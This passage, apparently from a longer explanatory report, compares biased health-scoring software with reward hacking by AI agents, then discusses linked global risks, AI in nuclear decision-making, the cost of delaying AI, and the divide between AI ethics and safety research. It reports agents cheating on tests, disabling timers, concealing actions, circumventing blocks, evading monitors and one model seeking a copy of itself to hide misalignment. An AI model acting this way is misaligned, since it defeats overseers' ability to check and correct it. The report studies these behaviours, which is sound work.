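*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves a slightly more general version. The fraction is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the true value. If the true value V and the error e have equal variances, the fraction is one half, so a score of 3 implies an expected true value of 1.5 and an expected error of 1.5. High scores are partly luck, so the top scorer's true value is likely to be lower than its score, even if nobody has cheated. But a score of 6 still implies an expected true value of 3, so under these assumptions raising the score is inefficient but never harmful.

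#### When the error depends on a person's group

Suppose two groups have the same distribution of need, but the error averages 0 in group A and −1 in group B, perhaps because people in group B find it harder to see a doctor. With equal variances, a score of 3 still implies an expected need of 1.5 in group A, but it implies (3 + 1) / 2, or 2, in group B. People in group B are therefore sicker on average than people in group A with the same score, as Black patients were in the health study.

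The effect on selection is much larger. If both variances are 1, about 1.7% of group A score above 3, compared with 0.23% of group B. People in group B are therefore about one-seventh as likely to get a place, even though their need is the same. More data on the same costs would not help, because a larger sample reduces random error but leaves the average error of −1 unchanged.

#### When an optimiser seeks out the error

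An AI agent that can inspect its tests can influence the error in its score, so that error is not random. The agent can try many actions and keep those that score well, and the easiest way to raise the score U may be to raise the error e. The error and the true value are then no longer independent, because an agent that fools the tests has less reason to solve the task.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend the formula to this case. (Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.) Let c be the covariance of V and e, which is negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. For normal variables, the fraction becomes:

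(var(V) + c) / (var(V) + var(e) + 2c)

Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the true value varies more than the error, which keeps this fraction positive. If the error varies more, the fraction can be negative. With var(V) = 1, var(e) = 4 and c = −1.5, it is −0.25, so higher scores are a sign of worse work, and a score of 3 implies an expected true value of −0.75.

Very large errors can also make optimisation harmful. Some distributions have "heavy tails", which means extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) explains that if the error has a heavier tail than the true value, the highest scores increasingly come from huge errors. Further optimisation becomes useless and, in the worst cases, reduces the true value. A loophole that gives full marks for no work is plausibly an error of this kind.

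Gao and colleagues observed such a reversal in an experiment. Human ratings are expensive, so they used a large AI model as the judge and trained smaller models to imitate its preferences. They then selected a language model's answers, or trained the model, to get high scores from the imitators. The judge's score rose at first and later fell, while the imitators' scores kept rising. The formula for independent normal variables cannot produce that fall, so either at least one of its assumptions is wrong here or another kind of failure is involved.

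When they simply picked the best of many answers, the judge's score R closely followed a curve:

R = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the selection has moved from the model's usual answers, α is the initial benefit, and β is the rate at which exploiting the proxy erodes it. The score peaks at d = α / (2β). Larger imitators trained on more data did better.

The hospital's software has something in common with this experiment, because the extra inputs that improved its cost forecasts made its selection of patients worse. But the software reproduced an error already in the spending records, rather than searching for errors to exploit.

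### Other shared causes

Both problems can arise when a system encounters conditions that its training did not cover. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes models that learned to find pneumonia in chest X-rays partly by recognising which hospital had taken the image. Some hospitals had more pneumonia than others, so this worked until the models saw unfamiliar scans. Anthropic found a similar problem in a language model that had learned to reward hack and then began to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Further training with human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

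Opacity makes both problems harder to find, though for somewhat different reasons. Companies usually keep commercial scoring software secret. Obermeyer and colleagues could identify the cause of the bias because they had the software's inputs, its objective and the patients' outcomes. Even the developer of a large language model cannot directly see what the model has learned. Developers can read the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, but this record is incomplete. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that models often cheated in AISI's cybersecurity tests without discussing it in their chain of thought.

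Poor evaluation failed to catch either problem. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used health algorithms, it judged them by how well they predicted cost, the proxy that caused the bias. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that conventional validity checks would also have approved the software. NIST, the US standards agency, asks that an AI test's scoring measure what the evaluator intends and resist gaming. The hospital's score did not measure what was intended, though no patient was gaming it. Tests of AI agents have to meet both requirements.

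Weak accountability is another shared cause. The health software's bias came to light because a hospital worked with outside researchers, and the manufacturer then chose to cooperate. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information. METR reports that OpenAI's review did not change the conclusions, but warns the public not to rely on the arrangement as formal oversight. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) found that researchers in AI ethics and AI safety share concerns about transparency, reproducibility and inadequate governance.

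### Where the likeness ends

Unlike the hospital's software, AI agents sometimes behave differently when researchers study them, and some exploit tests while apparently knowing that nobody wants them to. In METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the OpenAI model o3 produced a plan to copy the correct answer from the scoring system and disable the timer. When asked whether the plan followed the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten. On another task, it planned to reward hack in 80% of 20 runs, and the rate was still 80% when "Please do not cheat" was added to the instructions.

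In some more recent cases, AI agents have also concealed what they did. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both overstepped its task and acted deceptively. Every model that AISI checked for cheating tried to cheat. One of them was given a test that AISI had accidentally made impossible, and it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems.

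Not all of this is strategic. AISI's models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and AISI thinks some of them may have misunderstood the rules. Cheating on a test is also very different from escaping human control. In 2025 METR called the behaviour "relatively benign (if annoying)" because it was easy to detect. The Hugging Face breach was more serious because those agents acted outside their test.

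Strategic behaviour also makes good results harder to interpret. If an audit finds that the gap between Black and White patients has narrowed, the score has probably become fairer, but a new AI model that cheats less often in tests may be either more honest or better at hiding its cheating. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's visible faults somewhat reassuring, because they suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse ones. METR would worry more if future models showed far fewer faults, partly because OpenAI had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

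Algorithmic bias is usually easier to correct than a loss of control over AI. A hospital can change what its software predicts and rescore every patient, although some of the harm from missed care is permanent. A severe loss of control could leave people unable to correct the system at all.

AI systems can cause harm without making errors. The formula assumes that everyone agrees on the true value, but hospital managers may want to save money while patients want treatment. If the goal was to find expensive patients, the health software had little bias to correct. A perfect forecast of arrests could lead police to send still more officers to the neighbourhoods that already have the most. Even if face recognition works equally well for every ethnic group, a government could use it to track one of them. These harms come from the power to choose a system's purpose and impose it on other people,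 a central concern of AI ethics. Solving loss of control would not remove them, because an AI system that reliably obeys its owner can still be used against everyone else.

### Which remedies carry over?

Repairing the measure works for both problems. Obermeyer and colleagues replaced cost with a better measure of need. METR recommends that developers who catch a model exploiting a loophole repair the scoring instead of punishing the model. The repair is less likely to last with AI agents, because they may find another loophole. Rogero writes that after the Chinese developer Qwen blocked certain actions on the code-hosting site GitHub, its agents tried to get around the block with other commands.

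Developers can also combine several measures, as Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest and the health software's manufacturer did with its index. If two scores have independent errors, each with the same variance as the true value, averaging them halves the variance of the error. The expected true value for a score of 3 then rises from 1.5 with a single measure to 2 with the average. Averaging doesn't help if both scores have the same errors. For example, two measures of spending may both miss people who never see a doctor.

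A small, careful check can reveal a bad proxy before anyone relies on it. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested a method called AEquity on 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data, with equal numbers of Black and White patients. It reports that this sample was enough to identify the fairest of the three quantities in the earlier experiment. AI evaluators also read samples of what agents have done, though an agent may behave better when it recognises a test.

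Limiting information helps in both cases. The health model did better without past costs and demographic details, and o3's reward hacking was more than 43 times as common on a set of tasks where it could see the entire scoring function. Those tasks may also have been harder, which could explain part of the difference. GPT-5.6 Sol's search for concealed tests suggests that hiding the scoring function will work less well on more capable agents.

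Human review has been a weak remedy for bias. Of the patients doctors enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the figure to 26.9%. Reviewing AI agents is harder, because reviewers may need specialist knowledge to tell a clever solution from a fake one.

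Fairness measures are of little use against reward hacking. *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* describes several. Demographic parity requires a system to select the same share of each group, while equal opportunity requires it to select the same share of qualified people in each group. The two can conflict. If 20% of one group and 10% of another need care, a system that selects exactly those people satisfies equal opportunity but violates demographic parity. An agent that fakes its test results could satisfy both measures and still work badly for everyone.

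Developers need to be more careful when penalising agents. A developer can penalise a health model during training for a gap between groups, and the model will not try to conceal the gap. But an agent penalised whenever a monitor catches it cheating may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Rogero reports more success with "inoculation prompting", in which developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is allowed, so it does not learn to break instructions when it exploits a loophole. Researchers don't fully understand why this works, and it has no equivalent for software that only forecasts costs.

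Secure test environments and shutdown controls do not help a patient who was passed over because of a biased score, since the software has done nothing that such controls would stop. The corrected score would offer more Black patients a place in the programme, but it would not provide the transport, time off work or trust in doctors that many of them lacked.

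## Can one global risk make another more or less likely?

One global disaster can make another more likely or more damaging. A nuclear war would destroy hospitals that a country needs in an epidemic, and a severe pandemic could leave a government too weak to handle a crisis with a neighbour. Lists of global risks usually give each danger its own probability, which makes these dangers look separate. AI has many links to other risks, because people use it both in systems that could cause disasters and in systems meant to prevent them.

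### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Disaster researchers divide a risk into three parts. A hazard is the outside source of harm, such as an earthquake. Vulnerability is a weakness that lets the hazard do damage, such as badly built houses. Exposure is the contact between the two, since weak houses matter only if they stand in an earthquake zone. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, apply this scheme to human extinction and write it as a product:

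risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

Nobody can measure the parts precisely enough to multiply them, but the formula shows that people can reduce a risk without changing the hazard. For example, reinforcing houses reduces the risk from earthquakes, which nobody can prevent. The most extreme hazards are exceptions. Better institutions would not help if a physics experiment went wrong and made this region of space uninhabitable.

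Liu and colleagues sort vulnerabilities by how people come to have them. Some are part of being human, such as the need for food and air. Others exist because nobody has built a defence, such as a system to deflect asteroids, or because people built something without enough care, such as a centralised power grid that a solar flare could knock out. Governments also keep some weaknesses on purpose. The theorist Kenneth Boulding observed that nuclear weapons would deter nobody if they had no chance of going off. The United States is prepared to launch nuclear missiles on a warning of attack, although its warning systems can be wrong. This policy strengthens deterrence but makes accidental war more likely.

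*Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) describes a catastrophe by the critical system that fails, how the failure spreads worldwide, and why people did not prevent or limit it. For example, after a large asteroid impact, winds could carry dust around the world, blocking sunlight and ruining harvests. People would have failed to prevent the catastrophe because they had no way to deflect the asteroid.

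Avin and colleagues classified eight scenarios in this way, including the use of AI as a weapon. Asteroid impacts, volcanic super-eruptions and nuclear wars could all block sunlight, so a method of producing food without it would help after any of them. Such a method may therefore deserve more funding than it would seem to if only one of these risks were considered. They add that helping against several risks does not by itself make a project a priority, because its cost and chance of working still matter.

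The study of failed prevention is also relevant to AI. Before the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, the authorities that supervised Japan's nuclear industry were also responsible for promoting it. AI companies that decide for themselves whether their models are safe to sell have a similar conflict of interest.

### Risk factors and joint probabilities

A risk factor is a condition that makes a catastrophe more likely or worse but does not cause it by itself. In a cascade, one failure sets off another. Both ideas are easier to assess with numbers, even hypothetical ones.

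Suppose disaster A has a 5% probability this century and disaster B has a 2% probability, but B's probability is 10% if A happens. The chance of both is then:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) = 5% × 10% = 0.5%

If the disasters were independent, the chance of both would be 5% × 2%, or 0.1%. The link makes a double disaster five times as likely. The second disaster would strike a world already short of food, money and functioning governments, and might do permanent damage that neither would have done alone.

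The link lowers the chance of at least one disaster from 6.9%, if the disasters were independent, to 6.5% (5% + 2% − 0.5%). The expected number of disasters is the same in both cases, but linked disasters are more likely to happen together.

Given the same numbers, preventing A would cut B's probability from 2% to about 1.6%. Of B's 2%, 0.5 percentage points come from futures in which A happens. The other 1.5 points come from the 95% of futures without A, so B's probability in those futures is 1.5 / 95, or about 1.6%.

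That calculation assumes that A causes the extra risk. Two disasters can also be correlated because they share a cause. For instance, hostility between great powers might make both a nuclear war and a biological attack more likely. Better missile safeguards would then do little to prevent the biological attack, whereas better relations could reduce both risks.

### Decisive and accumulative AI catastrophe

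Most writing about existential risk from AI describes a sudden event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive hypothesis and contrasts it with an accumulative one. Accumulative risk is the risk that many smaller harms together weaken society until it suffers a catastrophe. The harms could build up in four steps:

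1. Different AI systems do local damage, for example by spreading false news, exposing private data or putting people out of work.
2. The damage spreads through particular connections, such as those between automated trading systems and the rest of the economy.
3. Separate kinds of damage make each other worse. People who no longer trust any news source may ignore sound advice in a financial crisis.
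4. Institutions become less able to correct mistakes, so each shock does more lasting harm, until one of them triggers a collapse from which society cannot recover.

In the decisive case, by contrast, a single system causes the trouble. It can reach almost every part of the economy, and it becomes harder to stop as it gains resources.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the slower process with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, surveillance is everywhere, and few people can tell real information from fake. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments are too busy with problems at home to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

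One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. That example offers limited support, because most economies recovered within a few years and the connections that spread the virus also carried vaccines. The story also depends on a blackout across three continents, which would be a disaster even in a healthy society, so it does not show that small harms could end civilisation without a very large one.

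Another objection is that nobody can predict how so many harms would interact. Kasirzadeh answers that this unpredictability is a reason to monitor the harms, and proposes testing the accumulative hypothesis with computer simulations. Until researchers run such tests, the hypothesis describes a possible route to catastrophe but gives little indication of how likely it is.

The distinction between decisive and accumulative risks still matters for policy. Kasirzadeh thinks decisive risks require central control over the most advanced AI, much as treaties limit the spread of nuclear weapons, while accumulative risks require many regulators who watch particular sectors and share what they find. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) add in *Against racing to AGI* that making AI systems do what their owners intend would not by itself remove accumulative risk. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk,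 and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh uses the same distinction to argue that a recent philosophical model of how humanity might survive AI needs to include more kinds of causes.

#### Can almost anything be a risk factor?

If small harms count because they may add up, then bad schools, loneliness and slow courts could all be risk factors for the end of civilisation. A label that broad doesn't help someone with a limited budget decide what to fund. A useful claim about a risk factor should include a specific path to catastrophe, an estimate of how much the factor changes the probability, and some reason to think that removing it would help.

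Chin proposes a method for the first of these tasks. The researcher identifies a hazard, the event it could lead to and the consequences, and then draws each step between them. The diagram also shows second-order effects, which are consequences of consequences. For example, automation might cause mass unemployment, which might in turn cause political breakdown.

A path to catastrophe becomes less likely with each uncertain step it requires. If a path has five steps, and each has a 10% chance of following from the one before, the chance of completing the path is 1 in 100,000. If each step has a 50% chance, it is 1 in 32. Because the result depends so heavily on these probabilities, someone who claims that a small harm could lead to catastrophe needs evidence about every step.

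A defender of the accumulative hypothesis could fairly reply that many paths are open at once. A thousand independent paths, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance, would give a total risk of about 1%. But closing one of those paths would achieve almost nothing, so it would make more sense to strengthen the things that many paths run through, such as power grids and reliable sources of news.

The biased health software is a weak candidate for a risk factor. Unfair treatment might make Black patients trust doctors less, and that distrust might reduce vaccination in a future pandemic, but no study has measured the whole path. A better reason for hospitals to correct the software is that sick people are missing out on care now. Launching missiles on warning is a much stronger candidate. The path from a false alarm to a nuclear war is short, and a government could close it by changing its orders.

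### AI and nuclear war

#### Early warning

Nuclear powers use satellites and radar to watch for missile launches. Agahi (2026) notes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that these systems are already semi-automated, and that AI could improve how they process, check and present information. The United States is modernising the network it uses to command its nuclear forces, so it has to decide how much AI to include.

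Better analysis could prevent accidents. In 1983 a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false. A system that recognised the reflection would not have needed his judgement. But people may also question a more accurate system less. The yearly chance of a launch in response to a false alarm is roughly:

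false alarms per year × chance that leaders act on a false alarm

Suppose, for illustration, that there is one serious false alarm every 10 years and a 1 in 1,000 chance that leaders act on it. The yearly risk is 1 in 10,000. If AI reduces false alarms to one every 50 years, but leaders trust the system so much that the chance of acting rises to 1 in 100, the yearly risk doubles to 1 in 5,000. So armed forces have to test both whether the AI makes fewer mistakes and how officers respond to the mistakes that remain.

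#### Decision support

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states (all but Israel and North Korea) have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) point out that language models could still influence those decisions by shaping the assessments and options that leaders see.

To find out what AI models would recommend, researchers wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, about half of them on how far to escalate a crisis. They varied which country was making the decision and sometimes added that its survival was in danger. Eight models each answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 responses.

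In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of responses. Most of these were threats. Google's Gemini was the most likely to recommend nuclear use, doing so 1.9% of the time, but it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

The models were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked escalation questions five times each, changing the order of the possible answers, and a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the questions. An official who consulted such a model twice might get different recommendations. The 2026 paper *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* reports a similar weakness. Some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

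In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, play rival leaders in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action that did not have to match it. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one without telling the opponent.

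Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none ever made concessions or withdrew. Full strategic nuclear attacks were rare but did happen. Time pressure changed the results sharply. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games but 75% of those with a deadline. Payne describes one model that seemed passive until it faced defeat at a deadline, when it became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons.

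These experiments give good reason to distrust a model's advice in a crisis, because small changes in the question can change the answer. They are much weaker evidence that AI would start a war. Payne's models played a game in which nobody could die, and Jensen and colleagues made the models choose from a fixed list. Both experiments used models older than today's best, and neither measured whether real officials would follow the advice. An earlier simulation of a crisis between the United States and China, which did not include nuclear options, found that language models could be more aggressive than national security experts.

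#### Cyberattack and the search for hidden weapons

Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how AI could weaken that ability. Autonomous weapons might disable the command network before anyone could respond, and AI analysis of intelligence data might reveal the positions of submarines and missiles. A country that expects to lose its weapons in a first strike has a reason to use them early. Even a false belief that a rival has these capabilities could give it that reason.

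An AI-assisted cyberattack could make a government fear that its nuclear command system is about to be disabled. A government that finds an intruder in the system may be unable to tell whether the intruder wants to disable it or only spy on it. AI can also help defenders find and repair flaws in the system's software. Whether attackers or defenders gain more will depend partly on how fast armed forces make repairs, and old military systems are often hard to update.

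Some effects work through politics. If leaders believe that the first country to build advanced AI will dominate the world, they may consider attacking a rival that is about to succeed. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. Their earlier survey experiments, which Payne discusses, suggest that people may find a threat more credible when it is backed by an automated system, because the leader has less power to back down. Such a system might deter an attack, but it would also make a mistake harder to stop, which is another weakness that a government could create on purpose.

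Scharre and Depp's *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) revisits their argument from two years earlier that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings both opportunities and risks. That still seems right, so governments have to examine each use of AI separately. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) warns that armed forces are already adding AI without adequate safety rules, and urges every nuclear-armed country to review its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of its weapons. Such reviews would be worthwhile even if AI will make nuclear war less likely overall, because they could also identify the uses of AI that help.

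### What does it cost to delay AI?

AI could also reduce other risks, for example by speeding up vaccine development. The same application can reduce one risk and increase another. Liu and colleagues suggest that AI surveillance might catch someone engineering a pandemic, but might also help a totalitarian government find its opponents and might expose nuclear weapons that were previously safe from attack.

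If advanced AI would make the world much safer from other dangers, delaying it has a cost. Let r be the yearly probability of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. Suppose that advanced AI would remove this risk completely, but that building it carries a one-time risk of catastrophe. That risk is p if developers build it now and q if they wait T years. The probabilities of survival are:

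Build now: 1 − p

Wait T years: (1 − r)^T × (1 − q)

When the risks are small, the second expression is close to 1 − rT − q. Waiting therefore costs about rT in survival probability, and it is worthwhile only if:

p − q > rT

Ord's estimates of the risks from engineered pandemics, nuclear war and climate change add up to about 3.5% over a century, or 0.035% a year. Delaying AI by ten years would therefore add about 0.35 percentage points of risk from these sources. Ord put the risk from AI at 10%, so building it now gives a 90% chance of survival. Waiting ten years to prepare would raise that chance to 90.7% if it cut the AI risk to 9%, but lower it to 89.9% if it cut the AI risk only to 9.8%.

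On these numbers, the delay is worthwhile if it removes about a thirtieth of the AI risk. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave much lower probabilities of extinction, and a rough calculation from their medians implies that a ten-year delay would have to remove about a fifth of the AI risk. People who think AI is fairly safe should therefore require a delay to remove a larger share of that risk, even if they think the other risks are small too.

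The calculation favors fast development by assuming that AI would remove every other risk at once. For example, no AI system can make two hostile governments disarm if they don't want to. If AI removed only half of the other risks, the added risk from delay would also halve. Governments could also spend the ten years reducing those risks by other means, such as improving disease surveillance or keeping fewer missiles on alert.

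It also treats the danger from AI as a single event. Bostrom distinguishes the risk of making a transition from the risk of remaining in a dangerous condition, which grows with time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that AI could cause a catastrophe long after the first advanced system proves safe, because later systems may be misaligned or fall into the wrong hands. If living with advanced AI adds a yearly risk a, the risk added by delay is about (r − a)T. When a is larger than r, waiting improves the chance of surviving to a given date even if it doesn't make the transition safer.

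The hardest question is whether waiting would make the transition safer. Advocates of speed argue that safety researchers need advanced models to study, so a pause might teach them little. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if developers work twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models. They add that laws and international agreements take time however good the models are. Their reply is persuasive if all the leading developers observe the delay. If only the most careful developer stops, a less careful one may build the system first, and the delay could then make the transition more dangerous.

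Finally, the formula leaves out people who, during a delay, would die of ordinary diseases that advanced AI might have helped to cure. Including them requires deciding how many lives saved today would justify a small increase in the risk of extinction, which depends heavily on how much weight one gives to future generations.

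## How separate are the research communities?

AI can affect the risks of pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, and algorithmic bias shares some technical causes with loss of control, so researchers who study these problems have reason to work together. Two recent studies used thousands of published papers to measure how far apart AI ethics and AI safety are, and another mapped research on global catastrophic risks. The studies found real gaps, but the most striking figures make the gap between AI ethics and AI safety look larger than it is.

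### Near-term and long-term concerns

People used to describe the dispute mainly as one between near-term and long-term concerns. In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) called the two sides presentists, who wanted attention on existing AI and its immediate successors, and futurists, who wanted it on AI that might one day transform the world.

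Early researchers such as Good expected human-level machines soon. When they turned out to be wrong, most of the field moved to narrow, practical systems, and many researchers came to see talk of superintelligence as bad for their reputations. The argument over superintelligence revived in the mid-2010s, after Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. Baum quotes Kate Crawford of Microsoft, who wrote in 2016 that fear of an existential threat was "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared this fear to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

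Baum thought the two sides disagreed partly because they started from different questions. Many futurists began with a concern for everyone who might ever live and asked which technologies could affect them most, while presentists asked what existing systems were doing to people. The principle that all lives count equally is a reason to oppose racial bias, but Baum noted the irony that futurists who extended it to the much larger number of people in the future had a reason to pay racial bias little attention.

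Baum proposed that people worried about current AI and people worried about future AI should join forces, since both cared about its effects on society. Together they would oppose researchers who wanted to build AI only for its intellectual interest. Both groups would benefit if caring about social effects became normal among AI researchers, because technology that is distant today will eventually be somebody's current project. This was a sensible basis for a truce, but it left out companies that build AI to make money, which now build the most advanced systems. It also didn't settle which social effects should have priority for research funding, as Baum acknowledged.

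Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, argued that people working on AI's current harms and people worried about the distant future needed each other's work. The long-term group should care about the policies and research directions chosen now because these could shape what happens much later. The group working on current harms could use the long-term group's forecasts and contingency plans. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, added that the two groups could support the same policy for different reasons.

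Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, objected to the labels themselves. One career guide defined near-term issues by date, as those that society already faces, but defined long-term issues by technology, as those that arise mainly with much more advanced AI. Prunkl and Whittlestone separated four questions that the labels had mixed together:

- Capabilities: does the research concern today's AI systems or much more advanced ones?
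- Impacts: does it concern immediate effects on society or effects far in the future?
- Certainty: do researchers understand the problem well, or is it speculative?
- Extremity: does the research cover harms of any size or mainly very large ones?

Each answer is a matter of degree. A project might concern systems slightly better than today's and their effects over the next decade.

The difference between capabilities and impacts matters because simple technology can have lasting effects. A biased lending program might use ordinary software, but if it stops families from buying homes, their grandchildren may be poorer. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought researchers had neglected such cases, along with questions about how AI might change particular industries in five to ten years. *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* (2020), from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, addressed these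 intermediate issues.

The labels also led people to misunderstand each other. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom with a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI being close. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the real disagreement was about how important and feasible it was to work on the problem already. Some other disagreements are moral, such as whether people alive today have a stronger claim to help than future people, and better forecasts would not resolve them.

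The Hugging Face breach makes the labels "near-term" and "long-term" even harder to use, because it made loss of control, the standard example of a long-term concern, a question about existing systems.

### Who writes papers together?

Roytburg and Miller (2026), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used co-authorship to measure how separate the two fields are. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias". A language model then removed papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

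Each remaining paper received a score:

score = safety keywords matched / (safety keywords matched + ethics keywords matched)

Papers that scored 1 counted as purely safety, those that scored 0 as purely ethics, and those in between as mixed. For example, a paper that matched three safety keywords and one ethics keyword would score 0.75. On this measure, 44.6% of the papers were purely safety, 45.9% were purely ethics and 9.5% were mixed.

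Roytburg and Miller scored authors in the same way, by combining the scores of their papers. They then drew a network of the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers, linking any two who had written a paper together. They report that 83.1% of the links joined people in the same community. Random pairing among people in two groups of similar size would give about 50%.

The 83.1% probably overstates how much researchers prefer their own side. Because authors get their labels from their papers, co-authors tend to get the same label automatically, and two people who wrote all their papers together always do. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks whose labels they had shuffled at random, but shuffling removes this effect only from the comparison networks, so the 83.1% still includes it.

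The paper's interpretation of the figure also can't be quite right. It claims that over four-fifths of collaborations are between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics. But if a purely safety author and a purely ethics author wrote a paper together, that paper would have to be purely about safety and purely about ethics at once. The links between the two communities must therefore involve people with mixed records whom the study counted on one side or the other. In the network, 51% of authors had mixed records.

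Some of those records may reflect shared vocabulary more than shared interests. The safety list includes "validation", for example, so a fairness paper that used the word would count as mixed. Roytburg and Miller tested the keywords on papers they had labelled by hand and found false-positive rates of 41% for safety and 56% for ethics, so they added the language model. It agreed with two human readers on more than 90% of a sample of its decisions. But the model only decided which papers to keep, and the keywords still determined the labels.

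#### How much depends on a few people?

Roytburg and Miller state in their abstract that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the safety and ethics communities, though their detailed results count authors, not papers. They took pairs of one safety author and one ethics author and found the shortest chain of co-authors between them. If Ana has written with Ben, and Ben has written with Chloe, the chain from Ana to Chloe has two links. The best-connected 5% of authors, about 230 people, were on 88.1% of the shortest chains, and the top 1% were on 58.0%.

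The divide between safety and ethics accounts for less than two percentage points of this concentration. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the top 5% of researchers were still on 86.4% of the chains, because a few people write many papers with many different co-authors and so connect almost any two groups in the network.

Removing the 400 best-connected authors raises the share of links within a community from 83.1% to 90.7%, which suggests that these authors do more than others to connect the two fields. Roytburg and Miller also call the connection extremely fragile, but their result is poor evidence of unusual fragility. When they remove 200 authors, the share of chains that run through the top 5% of authors falls to 50.8%, but it also falls to 47.5% with shuffled labels and to 18.3% when they rewire the links at random.

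The table gives the percentage of pairs of authors whom a chain of a given length or shorter connects.

| Longest chain allowed | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 links | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 links | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 links | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Of the mixed pairs, with one author from each community, 16.9% were within five links of each other. With random labels the share would be 21.5%, so the communities are somewhat separate. Pairs of ethics authors were even less likely to be that close, so part of the distance between the communities seems to arise because ethics researchers are loosely connected to each other. By seven links, the difference between mixed pairs and pairs from one community was no longer statistically significant.

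Co-authorship also understates contact between researchers, because they can read and use the work of people they never write with. The study leaves out preprints, company reports and blogs, where a lot of AI safety research first appears. It found a moderate separation between people who publish at conferences, but did not measure how much they learn from each other.

### What do the papers cover?

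Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the subjects of 3,550 papers on AI ethics and AI safety. The 1,770 ethics papers are the full proceedings of the two main AI ethics conferences since 2018. The two researchers found no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to AI safety, so they gathered 1,780 safety papers from other sources. An earlier review supplied 383, and the rest came from individual researchers and 35 organisations, including Anthropic, OpenAI and RAND. They stopped collecting papers in July 2025.

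This method avoids labelling papers by keyword, but it compares academic conferences with a collection drawn largely from laboratories and institutes. Some differences between the two sets of papers may therefore reflect where the researchers work. A company laboratory, for instance, has easier access to the inner workings of its own models than most university researchers do.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh listed the risks and remedies that each field studies. One of them then read every paper's title and abstract, in random order, and assigned each paper up to three categories from the lists. They counted a topic as shared if papers from one field's collection fit a category on the other field's list. Some of the main results on risks follow.

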